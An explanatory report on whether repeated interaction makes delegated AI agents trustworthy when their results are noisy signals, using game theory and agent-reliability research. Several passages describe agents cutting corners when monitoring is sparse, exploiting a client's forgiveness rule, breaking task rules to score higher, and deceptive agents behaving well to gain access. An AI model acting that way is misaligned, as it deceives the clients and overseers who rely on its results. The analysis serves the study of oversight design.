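# Does repeated interaction make AI agents trustworthy when monitoring is noisy?

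## What does repetition do for trust, and what is noisy monitoring?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, to carry out tasks for someone. Some agents now hand part of their work to other agents. In June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched a marketplace where AI agents hire each other and settle payments on their own, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). Ramesh (2026) reports in *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other* that agents there also build lasting reputations without human involvement.

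Suppose one agent, the client, hires another to reconcile a company's invoices every night. The client sees the results but never the work itself. The accounts balance most mornings, but sometimes they don't, even when the hired agent has worked carefully. Each time they don't balance, the client has to decide whether to let the hired agent keep full access to the books.

Game theorists treat such a relationship as a repeated game, in which the same interaction happens many times and each side can react to what happened before. Their best-known result is that someone who expects to deal with you again has something to lose by cheating you today, and if the loss is large enough, they do better by being honest.

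That makes an agent trustworthy in the sense that honesty is in its interest. People often mean instead that the agent is honest by disposition and would stay honest even if cheating benefited it. A client gets the same careful work from either kind of agent while the incentives hold, but may get very different work once they no longer do. Whether honesty benefits the agent is therefore a separate question from whether its record shows what kind of agent it is.

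Neither repetition nor noisy monitoring matters much when the client can easily check the work. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind framework for agents that delegate to other agents, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out that a client can verify a mathematical proof automatically, without trusting whoever wrote it, while open-ended research requires either a trusted agent or expensive oversight. They connect this to the principal-agent problem in economics, in which the party doing the work has its own motives and can withhold information. They think most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but expect this to change once agents act for many different users and organisations.

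### One round of the delegation game

A small game models the invoice case. The agent chooses whether to work carefully or cut corners, and at the same time the client chooses whether to trust the agent, giving it full access, or limit its access. The table gives the agent's payoff first and the client's second.

| | Client trusts | Client limits access |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent works carefully** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
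| **Agent cuts corners** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers come from *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013), in which a firm chooses high or low effort and a customer chooses a customised or a standard product. This report adapts that game into the delegation game.

Careful work lowers the agent's payoff by 1 whatever the client does, from 3 to 2 if the client trusts it and from 1 to 0 if the client limits access. An agent that cares only about these payoffs therefore cuts corners. The client can work this out, so it limits access, which earns it 1, rather than trusting the agent, which would earn it 0. Both end up with 1, although the agent would have earned 2 and the client 3 if the client had trusted the agent and the agent had worked carefully.

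This outcome is the only equilibrium of a single round, where an equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. If the client believes that the agent works carefully with probability x, trusting brings it 3x on average and limiting access brings it 2x + (1 − x), or 1 + x. Trusting is therefore better when x exceeds one half, but nothing in a single round gives the client grounds to believe that x is that high.

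The prisoner's dilemma is the symmetric counterpart of the delegation game, and the game experimenters mostly use. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2; if both defect, each gets 1; if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Both players therefore face the same payoffs as the agent in the delegation game. In the delegation game, only the agent is tempted to cheat, because the client does best by trusting an agent that works carefully.

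Language models play the one-round dilemma much as the theory predicts. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on the prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs and on three related games. When each game was played only once, all six models defected throughout.

### What repetition adds

Researchers studied repeated play of the prisoner's dilemma from the start. In the first experiment, in early 1950, two of their colleagues played it a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

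How much repeated interaction can encourage honesty depends on how much players value future payoffs. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to the current one. It reflects both impatience and the chance that there is no next round. If an agent values tomorrow's payoff at 0.9 of today's, and the client returns with probability 0.5, then δ is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Tewolde and colleagues include only the chance that the game ends, using a biased coin after each round to decide whether another follows.

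Trust here depends on neither side knowing which round is the last. Suppose both sides know that it is round 100. That round is then a one-round game, so the agent cuts corners in it. Nothing the agent does in round 99 can change that, so it cuts corners in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Mailath and Samuelson note that when the last round and the payoffs are known, the only equilibrium that survives this backward reasoning is distrust in every round.

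Now suppose the game repeats with no known end. Assume for the moment that monitoring is perfect, so the client learns for certain after each round whether the agent worked carefully. The client plays a strategy called grim trigger, which means it trusts the agent until the agent first cuts corners, then limits its access permanently. The agent then compares two streams of payoffs. We multiply every discounted sum by (1 − δ) to keep the numbers on the scale of the table, so that a payoff of 2 in every round is worth 2.

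1. Working carefully in every round brings 2, 2, 2 and so on, which is worth 2.
2. Cutting corners now brings 3 in this round. From the next round on the client limits access, the agent's best reply is to go on cutting corners, and it earns 1 each time.
3. The present round has weight 1 − δ and all later rounds together have weight δ, so this second stream is worth 3(1 − δ) + δ.
4. Honesty pays if 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ. The right-hand side equals 3 − 2δ, so the condition is δ ≥ 1/2.

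By cheating, the agent gains 1 today and loses 1 in every later round. At δ = 0.9, honesty is worth 2 and cheating 1.2, so the agent stays honest. The agent above has δ = 0.45, which makes cheating worth 2.1, so it cheats. A patient agent gains nothing by waiting to cheat, because it faces the same comparison after any history without cheating.

The threat works only if the client would carry it out. It would, because once both sides expect cut corners and limited access, neither gains by doing anything else. The client does not need to be patient, because its choice in every round is already the best one for that round. Mailath and Samuelson give the firm a new customer every period. A hundred one-time clients can discipline the agent as well as one client who hires it a hundred times, if each sees the record. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, both sides face temptation, so both need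 δ ≥ 1/2.

Grim trigger is one of many possible strategies. The folk theorems describe what repetition can achieve in general. If the players are patient enough, almost any division of payoffs that the game makes possible can be the average result of some equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the others could force it down to. For the delegation game with a succession of clients, Mailath and Samuelson show that the average payoffs a sufficiently patient agent can earn are exactly those between 1 and 2.

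The bottom of that range is permanent distrust, which remains an equilibrium however patient the agent is. If the client limits access every night no matter what, careful work lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and brings it no benefit. If the agent always cuts corners, the client is right to limit access. Other equilibria fall in between, with the two sides trusting each other only on some nights. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, consider the large number of equilibria a serious weakness of repetition as a route to cooperation between AI systems, since a player still has to work out which equilibrium the others are playing. They also worry that cooperation could be brittle. In earlier work by Moon and Conitzer on players who hear about each other's defections through a social network, a gradual change in conditions could tip the whole group from full cooperation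 to none.

So even with perfect monitoring, repetition makes honesty possible without making it the only sensible way to play.

### Signals instead of conduct

The derivation assumed that the client learns for certain what the agent did. Without that assumption, the client has only a signal, such as whether the morning's accounts balance. Suppose careful work produces an acceptable result with probability p = 0.9, and cutting corners produces one with probability q = 0.6.

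| | Acceptable result | Unacceptable result |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent works carefully** | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **Agent cuts corners** | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Under noisy monitoring, which economists call imperfect monitoring, honest work sometimes looks bad and cheating often looks fine. Over ten nights, a careful agent has a 65% chance of at least one unacceptable result (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An agent that cuts corners has about a 22% chance of getting through three nights without one (0.6³). A bad result is four times as likely after cut corners as after careful work (40% versus 10%), so a single one is evidence of cheating but far from proof. Mailath and Samuelson cite a result for an extreme case, p = 2/3 and q = 1/3, in which no amount of patience can sustain trust through incentives alone.

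The client cannot infer what the agent did from its own payoff if the payoffs in the first table are averages over good and bad mornings. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, the table's figures for a client who trusts are consistent with an acceptable result being worth 4 to the client and an unacceptable one −6. Careful work then yields an average of 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3, and cutting corners yields 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0. On any given morning the client sees only whether it got 4 or lost 6, which is the same information as the signal.

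### Where the noise comes from in AI agents

Some of the noise comes from how language models produce text. They usually choose each next word, or fragment of a word, at random from a weighted list, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 real software problems. The share of problems an agent solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. Setting the temperature to zero, which should remove the randomness, did not help, because hardware rounding and the way servers batch requests still changed the results slightly. Two runs typically diverged within the first few percent of the text and then reached different solutions.

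One agent in that study, built on an open model tuned for coding, solved 34.4% of the problems in a single attempt and 15.5% of them five times out of five. If every problem had been equally hard for it, it would have solved only about 0.5% of them five times out of five. Much of the variation therefore came from differences between problems rather than between attempts at the same problem. This variation is also noise to a client who cannot tell whether a night's invoices were hard or easy. Output variance here means all the variation in results that is not explained by the agent's choice to work carefully or cut corners.

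In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six combinations of coding agent and model 52 times each on the same job, improving a program that predicts flight delays. The typical spread between identical runs was larger than the gap between the best and worst combinations. When two combinations were compared using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time.

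*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released up to mid-2026, running each task five times and then repeating the tasks with paraphrased instructions. All the models were inconsistent in whether they succeeded on a given task, and some were also sensitive to rephrasing, like changing "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan".

Tools can also fail. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) lists timeouts, rate limits, partial responses and changes in data formats as faults that agents meet in use but seldom in tests. When Rabanser and colleagues injected such faults with a probability of 20%, most models coped. But an agent's results can also depend on parties it does not control. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes a financial institution delegating to an agent that relies on a data provider, a wallet operator or another agent, each with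 its own suppliers.

Finally, the grader may reject correct work or accept wrong work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used benchmark, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Some tests rejected correct work for lacking details that the instructions never mentioned; others checked so little that incomplete work passed. The company Datacurve found that the same benchmark's graders rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. (Neither figure is a value of p or q, which depend on how the agent worked and not on whether its solution was correct.) A test can also miss what the client cares about. *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, found that the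 people who maintain the software would refuse many of the changes that an automated grader had passed.

Clients who cannot write a test often ask another language model to judge the work. In *OpenComputer* (2026), such a judge agreed with human reviewers on 95 of 120 computer tasks, while a hard-coded checker agreed on 113. Agreement alone doesn't show what the judge misses, a criticism that *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes of most research on model judges. This matters here because missed cheating raises q.

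There are two reasons to be careful with fixed values of p and q. First, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rates can depend on whose work it is reading, so a client cannot safely estimate them on one agent and apply them to another. The second, more serious reason is that q can be greater than p, in which case good results count as evidence against the agent. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that the agent had broken the task's rules about which data it could use in 10 of their 312 runs, and those 10 included the seven highest scores. They make no claim about intent, but a client who had set its passing score just above the best rule-abiding score would have accepted only rule-breaking runs. The example with 0.9 and 0.6 assumes that careful work looks better on average, and a client needs some reason to believe this about its own jobs.

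### What exactly is hidden?

Research on noisy games separates errors in acting from errors in observing. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) studies errors in acting, where a player means to cooperate but accidentally defects. *Asymptotic behavior of strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (Ioannou, 2014) adds errors in observing, and allows a player to misperceive its own action as well as its opponent's. An AI agent can misperceive its own action when, for example, a tool reports that it saved a file that never reached the disk.

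Errors in the work and errors in the grading both affect p and q. Suppose that careful work yields correct accounts seven times in eight and cut corners yield them half the time, and that the grader passes all correct accounts and one in five incorrect ones. Then p is 0.875 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.9, and q is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. A perfect grader would widen the gap between them only from 0.3 to 0.375, because the remaining errors come from the work. By separating the two kinds of error, a client can tell what it can fix by buying better checks. The client in the delegation game sees only results. The distinction would matter less if it could also see what the agent had been trying to do, as players can in the experiments in *It's the thought that counts* (Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, 2015), where actions go wrong at random but intentions stay visible.

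Who sees the signal also matters. Under public monitoring, everyone sees the same signal, such as a rating posted on a marketplace. Under private monitoring, each party sees only its own, such as the results of tests that a client runs and doesn't share. An agent that loses access after a private bad signal may not know why, and may mistake the client's response for an unprovoked attack.

The most fundamental distinction is between hidden action and hidden type. With hidden action, the client knows what the agent wants but cannot see what it does. All the reasoning about δ applies to this case, where everyone knows the agent is opportunistic and the question is whether the threat of losing access keeps it careful. With hidden type, the client does not know what sort of agent it has hired. The agent might be committed to honesty, opportunistic and honest only when that benefits it, or deceptive,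 behaving well to gain an opportunity to act against those who trust it.

Everyday talk of reputation blurs the difference between an agent's incentive to behave well and evidence about its type. Mailath and Samuelson observe that in a plain repeated game, the situation after any history is the same as at the beginning. A year of careful work under a grim-trigger bargain therefore gives clients no reason to think careful work is more likely now than at the start, even though people would say the agent had earned a good name. Clients can learn about the agent itself from its record only if they were unsure of its type to begin with, which is the starting point of formal reputation models. Even then, the record changes their beliefs only to the extent that different types would have behaved differently.

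While the bargain holds, committed, opportunistic and deceptive agents can all behave alike. A committed agent works carefully and gets acceptable results nine times in ten. So does an opportunistic agent whose δ is well above the level it needs, and so does a deceptive agent that is waiting for access to something more valuable than invoices. After a thousand nights, about nine hundred of them with acceptable results, the client can be almost certain that the agent has mostly worked carefully, but knows no more about why than it did at the start.

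## How does noise break cooperation, and what does forgiveness repair?

A client playing grim trigger never has to punish a careful agent under perfect monitoring, but it eventually does so when it sees only results. A careful agent's result is acceptable with probability p = 0.9 each night, so a client that never forgives abandons the agent after ten nights on average. About 52% of careful agents lose access within seven nights (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52).

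These accidents make honesty less valuable to the agent. Let V be the value the agent gets from working carefully for as long as the client trusts it.

1. Tonight the agent earns 2, which has weight 1 − δ.
2. With probability 0.9 the result is acceptable, and the agent faces the same situation tomorrow, worth V. With probability 0.1 the client limits access permanently, which leaves the agent with 1 a night.
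3. So V = 2(1 − δ) + δ(0.9V + 0.1). At δ = 0.9 this gives V = 1.53, compared with 2 under perfect monitoring.
4. For an agent that always cuts corners, the same calculation with 3 in place of 2 and q = 0.6 in place of 0.9 gives 1.43.

Honesty is still slightly better for the agent than dishonesty at δ = 0.9, but the lowest δ at which this holds has risen from 1/2 to 5/6. A more patient agent is more honest, but the arrangement also becomes more wasteful. At δ = 0.99 honesty is worth only 1.09, because nearly all of the agent's future comes after its first unlucky night.

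### Tit-for-tat and its echoes

Grim trigger is an extreme strategy, so a milder one such as tit-for-tat might do better. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Suppose two such players, A and B, play the prisoner's dilemma, and A defects by accident in round 2.

| Round | A | B | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 2, 2 |
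| 2 | defects by accident | cooperates | 3, 0 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0, 3 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 3, 0 |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | 0, 3 |

After an accidental defection, the two players take turns defecting until one of them makes another mistake. If the player due to defect cooperates by mistake, both return to cooperation. If the player due to cooperate defects by mistake, both then defect in every round until the next error.

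In the long run the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four combinations of moves, because each combination leads to a different next one and errors are equally likely to divert the pair in either direction. Each player's average payoff is therefore (2 + 0 + 3 + 1)/4 = 1.5, which is what two players tossing coins would earn. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat's average payoff falls this far even at arbitrarily low levels of noise. The error rate affects only how soon this happens. If each move goes wrong 1% of the time, the first error comes after about 50 rounds on average.

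Errors reduce payoffs less in short games than in long ones. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) calculates payoffs for a game that lasts eight rounds on average, in which cooperating gives the other player four times what the cooperator gives up. Two tit-for-tat players can expect 48 points each without errors, 35 if one move in sixteen goes wrong, and 31 if one in eight does. For two grim-trigger players, the figures are 48, 26 and 20.

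They also prove that two players using tit-for-tat are never in equilibrium when moves can go wrong. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, a player who defects gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round if the other player retaliates. That comparison is the same whatever happened in the previous round. If it favours cooperating, a player facing tit-for-tat should cooperate even after the other player defects, and if it favours defecting, the player should always defect, so tit-for-tat is not the best response in either case.

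### Punishing bad luck

All this suggests that players should punish less, but Green and Porter (1984) explain in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* why they can't stop entirely. Their example is a cartel, a group of firms that hold back production to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produced, and the price can fall because of weak demand as well as overproduction. The firms hold back until the price falls below an agreed trigger. For a fixed number of periods, they all produce the larger amount that would be best for each in a single round, and then hold back again.

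In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows it. When the price falls below the trigger, they all know that weak demand is the cause, but they start the price war anyway. If they ignored low prices, every firm would overproduce, because none would be punished for it. No firm gains by sitting out a price war once the others have started it. Green and Porter argue that recurring price wars can sustain a working cartel, whereas economists often took them as a sign that firms were trying and failing to form one.

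The invoice client can do the same by limiting access for a fixed number of nights after each unacceptable result and then restoring it. At δ = 0.9, seven nights are too few, because honesty is worth 1.680 to the agent and cutting corners 1.695. With eight nights the values are 1.661 and 1.656, so the agent works carefully whenever it has full access. The agent also does better than under permanent punishment, which left it with 1.53. But even an agent that never abuses the client's trust goes through cycles of, on average, ten nights with full access followed by eight without. The client learns nothing about the agent from these interruptions, and imposes them to keep honesty worthwhile without concluding that the agent cheated.

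### Generosity

Generous tit-for-tat always repays cooperation with cooperation and forgives a defection with probability g. Forgiveness stops cycles of retaliation, but a player who forgives too often can be exploited.

For very patient players and rare errors, the highest safe forgiveness rate g is 1/2. Above that rate, a partner gains by defecting, whether once or in every round. A partner that defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 3 − 2 = 1. In the next round it faces retaliation with probability 1 − g, which lowers its payoff by 2 − 0 = 2. The defection brings no net gain if 2(1 − g) ≥ 1, or g ≤ 1/2. A partner that defects in every round gets 3 when forgiven and 1 otherwise. This is no better than the 2 it gets from cooperating if 3g + (1 − g) ≤ 2, which also gives g ≤ 1/2.

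The same derivation works for other payoffs. Much of the literature uses 5 for defecting alone, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. The first condition then becomes 3(1 − g) ≥ 2, or g ≤ 1/3, and the second becomes g ≤ 1/2, so the limit is 1/3. Grim (1996) reports in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* that Nowak and Sigmund found the same rate in 1992 when they simulated evolution among strategies that make errors. Grim repeated their simulation with 121 strategies. Near-constant defectors did well at first, then a slightly error-prone tit-for-tat displaced them, and strategies that forgave 10%, 20% and finally 30% of defections took over in turn. When Grim placed the players on a grid where each met only its neighbours, the best rate appeared to be 2/3, so the best rate also depends on which players meet.

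If each player forgives a defection half the time (g = 1/2), an accident leads to only one further defection on average. When 1% of moves go wrong, two such players get a long-run average payoff of 1.98 per round, compared with 1.5 without forgiveness. When 10% go wrong, they still average 1.83. Forgiveness helps with both errors in acting and errors in observing, because a forgiving player doesn't need to know which occurred. Boyd and Mathew (2021) caution that forgiveness has only been shown to work when errors in observing are rare.

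Molander concludes that a player can add some generosity without risking exploitation. This is true in the sense that a constant defector earns 2 against a player with g = 1/2, no more than it would get by cooperating. But the forgiving player averages only 0.5 against that defector, whereas tit-for-tat would soon get 1. An agent with a reason to cheat beyond these payoffs could keep imposing that loss.

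In the delegation game, the client has no room for this kind of generosity. If it limits access for one night after every unacceptable result, an agent that cuts corners gains 1 and raises the chance of a limited night by 0.3. The agent loses 2 on a limited night, so its expected loss is at most 0.6, and it cuts corners even though the client never forgives. A client can forgive some bad results and still deter cheating only if its punishments are stronger than deterrence requires, and noisy results make each punishment a weaker deterrent.

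### Contrition

The player who made the mistake can make amends, instead of the injured player forgiving. Contrite tit-for-tat tracks each player's standing. A player loses good standing by defecting against someone who has it, and regains it by cooperating. A player in good standing defects only against one in bad standing, and a player in bad standing cooperates.

If A defects by accident, B retaliates in the next round while A cooperates, and both then cooperate again. Each player gets 3 over those two rounds instead of 4. A constant defector gains nothing from contrition, since it gets 3 once and then 1 in every later round, the same as against ordinary tit-for-tat.

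But contrition works only if both players agree about what happened. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) find in *The logic of contrition* that contrition copes much better than tit-for-tat with errors in acting but is vulnerable to errors in perception. Suppose A cooperates and B mistakenly sees a defection. B retaliates, believing this is justified. A knows it cooperated, so it treats B's defection as unprovoked and defects in return. Each now thinks the other is in bad standing, and both keep defecting until another error happens to break the cycle. *Don't Look Back in Anger* describes the same trap in conflicts where the two sides tell different histories and neither will apologise because each believes it is owed an apology.

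An AI agent has to know that it failed before it can make amends. It can learn this from an error message, but it has no way to know when it wrongly believes it saved a file, or when it loses access because of a test result it never saw.

Wu and Axelrod compared the two repairs using tournaments, simulations and theory. Generous tit-for-tat did very well against players that had not adapted to noise, but contrite tit-for-tat restored cooperation even faster when the others had adapted. They also considered Pavlov, a strategy that repeats its last move after a high payoff and switches after a low one. Two Pavlov players recover from an accident after one round of mutual defection. But a constant defector can exploit Pavlov. With the payoffs here, the defector gets 3 and 1 in alternate rounds, starting with 3, which is slightly better than cooperating if it discounts the future at all.

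### Waiting for several bad results

A client can also wait before punishing, and limit access permanently only after two unacceptable results in a row. A careful agent then lasts 110 nights on average before the limit applies, instead of 10, and an agent that always cuts corners lasts about 9 instead of 2.5. This rule seems to separate the two much better than grim trigger does.

An agent that understands the rule can exploit it by cutting corners after every acceptable result and working carefully after every unacceptable one. Such an agent lasts 35 nights on average and cuts corners on 25 of them. At δ = 0.9, this strategy is worth 2.40 to the agent, compared with 1.93 for honesty. The client averages less than 1 a night while it trusts such an agent, so it would do better never to trust the agent.

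At δ = 0.99, however, honesty is worth 1.53 and the exploiting strategy only 1.45. An agent this patient minds being one unlucky night away from permanent distrust, even if it plans to be careful that night. The rule therefore keeps a very patient agent honest, although it gives a fairly patient one a reason to cheat. The very patient agent also gets far more than the 1.09 it would get from a client that never forgave.

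Fudenberg and colleagues found a related effect in the prisoner's dilemma. When cooperation is worth four times its cost, players can sustain a version of grim trigger that waits for two bad rounds in a row, but only if between 3.3% and 27.8% of moves go wrong. Without errors, a player could defect once and go unpunished. Errors make that risky, because an error in the next round would trigger permanent punishment. The more forgiving tit-for-two-tats, which defects once after two defections in a row and then gives the other player another chance, was not an equilibrium at any of the payoffs they tested, because a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating can always exploit it.

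Waiting helps with errors in acting and in observing because a good result is likely to follow either one. It helps less when bad luck comes in runs, for example if the client's invoices were hard for a whole week.

### What people do

To see which of these strategies people use, Fudenberg and colleagues had 384 subjects play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8, and in the main treatments the computer reversed each chosen move with probability 1/8. Subjects learned when it had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed their partner's. The researchers varied the payoffs so that cooperating gave the other player 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times what it cost the cooperator.

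Subjects cooperated 32% of the time at a ratio of 1.5, where constant defection is the only equilibrium, and 49% of the time at a ratio of 2, which is the prisoner's dilemma above in different units. They cooperated 61% of the time at 2.5 and 59% at 4. These sessions had errors in one move in eight. In additional sessions at a ratio of 4, subjects cooperated 78% of the time without errors and 82% when one move in sixteen went wrong. The lower error rate therefore did not measurably reduce cooperation, but the higher one did.

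Noise also made people slower to punish. At a ratio of 4, subjects kept cooperating after a partner's first defection 42% of the time when there were no errors, 77% at the lower error rate and 66% at the higher one. Many said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was a mistake. In every treatment where cooperation could be an equilibrium, the most profitable strategy that people used waited for more than one defection before punishing.

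About 23% of subjects in the noisy treatment at a ratio of 4 seem to have defected constantly, even though constant defection earned around 21 points per game and tit-for-two-tats earned around 30. Some almost never tried cooperating, so they had little chance to discover that it earned more. The most profitable strategies would have been to defect in the first round and then play patiently, relying on the other player's tolerance. The researchers estimated that virtually nobody did this. It would have earned only 0.2% to 5.3% more than the best cooperative strategy, which may be why people missed it, but a client shouldn't assume that an AI agent would miss it too.

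The main result of *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* has held up, and FORRT's catalogue lists a successful replication from 2016. The strategies people used are less settled. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues reanalysed the data in *It's Payback Time* and found that a strategy similar to tit-for-tat explains most of the play previously attributed to it. Unlike tit-for-tat, that strategy can be an equilibrium. The kind of noise also matters. Rand and colleagues found more cooperation when subjects could see what their partner had intended. In *Noisy Payoffs in Prisoner's Dilemma*, Evans and Sesmero (2022) made the payoffs noisy, so that subjects could wrongly infer what their partner had done, and found that this reduced cooperation. Their set-up is closer to the invoice client's position.

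### Trust as watching less

A client can also forgive errors by not seeing them. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as reduced monitoring. In its model, each check of a partner's move lowers the player's payoff. A trusting player starts with tit-for-tat and checks every round. Once it has seen enough cooperation, it checks only one round in four at random and otherwise cooperates. If a check reveals a defection, it goes back to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game.

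The researchers simulated a population of 100 players who tend to copy those with higher payoffs. Besides trusting players, the population could include constant cooperators, constant defectors, ordinary tit-for-tat players and exploiters, who cooperate until their partner relaxes its checks and then always defect. In the prisoner's dilemma, adding trusting players and exploiters increased cooperation, most of all when about 2% to 3% of moves went wrong. Tit-for-tat players retaliate after every accidental defection, whereas trusting players miss three in four and keep cooperating. Some of the advantage also comes from checking less often, because each check lowers a player's payoff. As the error rate rose, constant defectors became more common and trusting players rarer, but many trusting players remained at an error rate of 5%.

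Checking less often also protects exploiters. When the trusting player checks one round in four, an exploiter defects for four rounds on average before being noticed. When the trusting player checks only 4% of rounds, the exploiter defects unnoticed for about 21 of the remaining 47 rounds of a fifty-round game. With the payoffs used here, it gains 1 in each of those rounds and loses 1 in each round after that, so it almost breaks even. In the simulations, checking 4% of rounds instead of 25% reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but increased it in games with less temptation to defect. Perret and colleagues fixed the amount of checking in advance instead of letting it evolve, and their trusting players never regain trust after losing it.

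Checks in this model also reveal what the partner did, whereas the invoice client sees only a result. Suppose the client reads the results on one night in four, chosen at random, and permanently limits access after the first bad one it reads. An honest agent then keeps its access for 40 nights on average, compared with 10 when the client reads every result, but honesty is the better choice only if δ is at least 0.95, up from 0.83. For an agent with δ = 0.99, honesty is worth 1.29, up from 1.09. At δ = 0.9, honesty is worth 1.82 and cutting corners 2.05, so an agent that would be honest if the client read every result now cuts corners.

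## How much noise can cooperation survive?

At δ = 0.9, limiting access for eight nights after each unacceptable result gives a careful agent a payoff of 1.661 a night. If every client considers only its own night, other punishments could hardly do better, because no equilibrium gives the agent more than 1.67 a night, however patient it is.

### What a bad result has to cost

The limit follows from the running example's p = 0.9 and q = 0.6.

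1. Cutting corners gains the agent 1 tonight.
2. It raises the chance of an unacceptable result from 0.1 to 0.4, an increase of p − q = 0.3.
3. To deter cheating, an unacceptable result must therefore cost the agent at least 1/0.3 = 3.33 more in later payoffs than an acceptable one, counted in tonight's terms.
4. A careful agent gets an unacceptable result one night in ten, so bad luck costs it 0.1 × 3.33 = 0.33 a night on average.
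5. Good results cannot make up for this, because the most they can bring is more of the best arrangement available. The agent's best payoff is 2 − 0.33 = 1.67.

The same steps work for any p and q. Let L be the likelihood ratio of a bad result, meaning how many times more probable it is after cut corners than after careful work: L = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is 4 here. Then

loss per round = gain from cheating ÷ (L − 1).

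In the delegation game, the gain is 1 and the loss is (1 − p)/(p − q). Economists usually credit this formula to *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991). *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) applies the theory to the payoffs used here and finds that a patient agent can earn anything from 1 to 2 − (1 − p)/(p − q).

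The formula does not depend on the agent's patience. Suppose the client holds a public lottery after each unacceptable result and, with some fixed probability, permanently limits the agent's access. To deter cheating, that probability has to be 56% at δ = 0.9 but only 5% at δ = 0.99, because a more patient agent has more to lose. Honesty is worth 1.67 in both cases. Grim trigger gave a very patient agent only 1.09 because it punished far more than was needed to deter cheating.

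The ceiling also explains why waiting for two bad results in a row failed at δ = 0.9. Honesty under that rule would have given the agent a payoff of 1.93, which is above the ceiling of 1.67, so some other strategy had to give it a higher payoff.

Trust disappears when the loss reaches 1, because the agent then does no better than under permanent distrust. This happens when a bad result is at most twice as likely after cheating as after careful work. With p = 0.75 and q = 0.5, it is exactly twice as likely, so the agent's best payoff is 2 − 1 = 1 and clients limit access every night even if δ is 0.9999. The ratio is also two in Mailath and Samuelson's extreme case, where p = 2/3 and q = 1/3. An agent with p = 0.9 reaches this threshold at q = 0.8, so the threat of losing future work cannot keep it honest if it can cut corners, gain 1 and still produce acceptable results four nights in five.

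Even when the agent earns a high payoff, it may not work carefully very often. Cripps and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which the agent tosses a coin every night to decide whether to work carefully, whatever has happened before. Clients always trust it after a good result. After a bad one they trust it less often, at a rate that makes careful and careless work equally profitable for the agent. This equilibrium requires clearer signals than those in the running example. With p = 0.9, q = 0.3 and δ = 0.9, clients trust the agent only 7% of the time after a bad result. The agent earns 1.83, the most it can get in any equilibrium, while clients average 1.5, half of what they would get if the agent always worked carefully.

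All this applies to short-lived clients, who either hire the agent once or return but always choose what is best for that night. Fudenberg and Levine (1994), in *Efficiency and observability with long-run and short-run players*, show more generally that a long-lived player facing short-lived ones can usually earn more if the short-lived players can observe its actions. The ceiling also assumes that clients know the agent is opportunistic. If they think it might be committed to honesty, a patient agent can earn more than the ceiling for a time.

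### Clients who stay

A client that stays for years can reward good results as well as punish bad ones. It could keep a running account for the agent, adding 1/3 for each acceptable result and subtracting 3 for each unacceptable one. A careful agent breaks even on average, because 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.1 × 3. An agent that cuts corners loses an average of 1 a night (0.6 × 1/3 − 0.4 × 3 = −1), which cancels its gain from doing so.

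The agent can spend a positive balance on nights when the client gives it full access and knowingly lets it cut corners. The agent gets 3 on such a night instead of 2. No short-lived client would agree to this, since it would get 0 instead of the 1 from limiting access. A long-lived client can agree, because it gets careful work on nearly all the other nights. A cash bonus would serve the same purpose with less waste. After n nights, a careful agent's balance is typically about √n away from zero. After 10,000 nights that is about 100, so settling it takes about one night in a hundred. For very patient players the waste is negligible.

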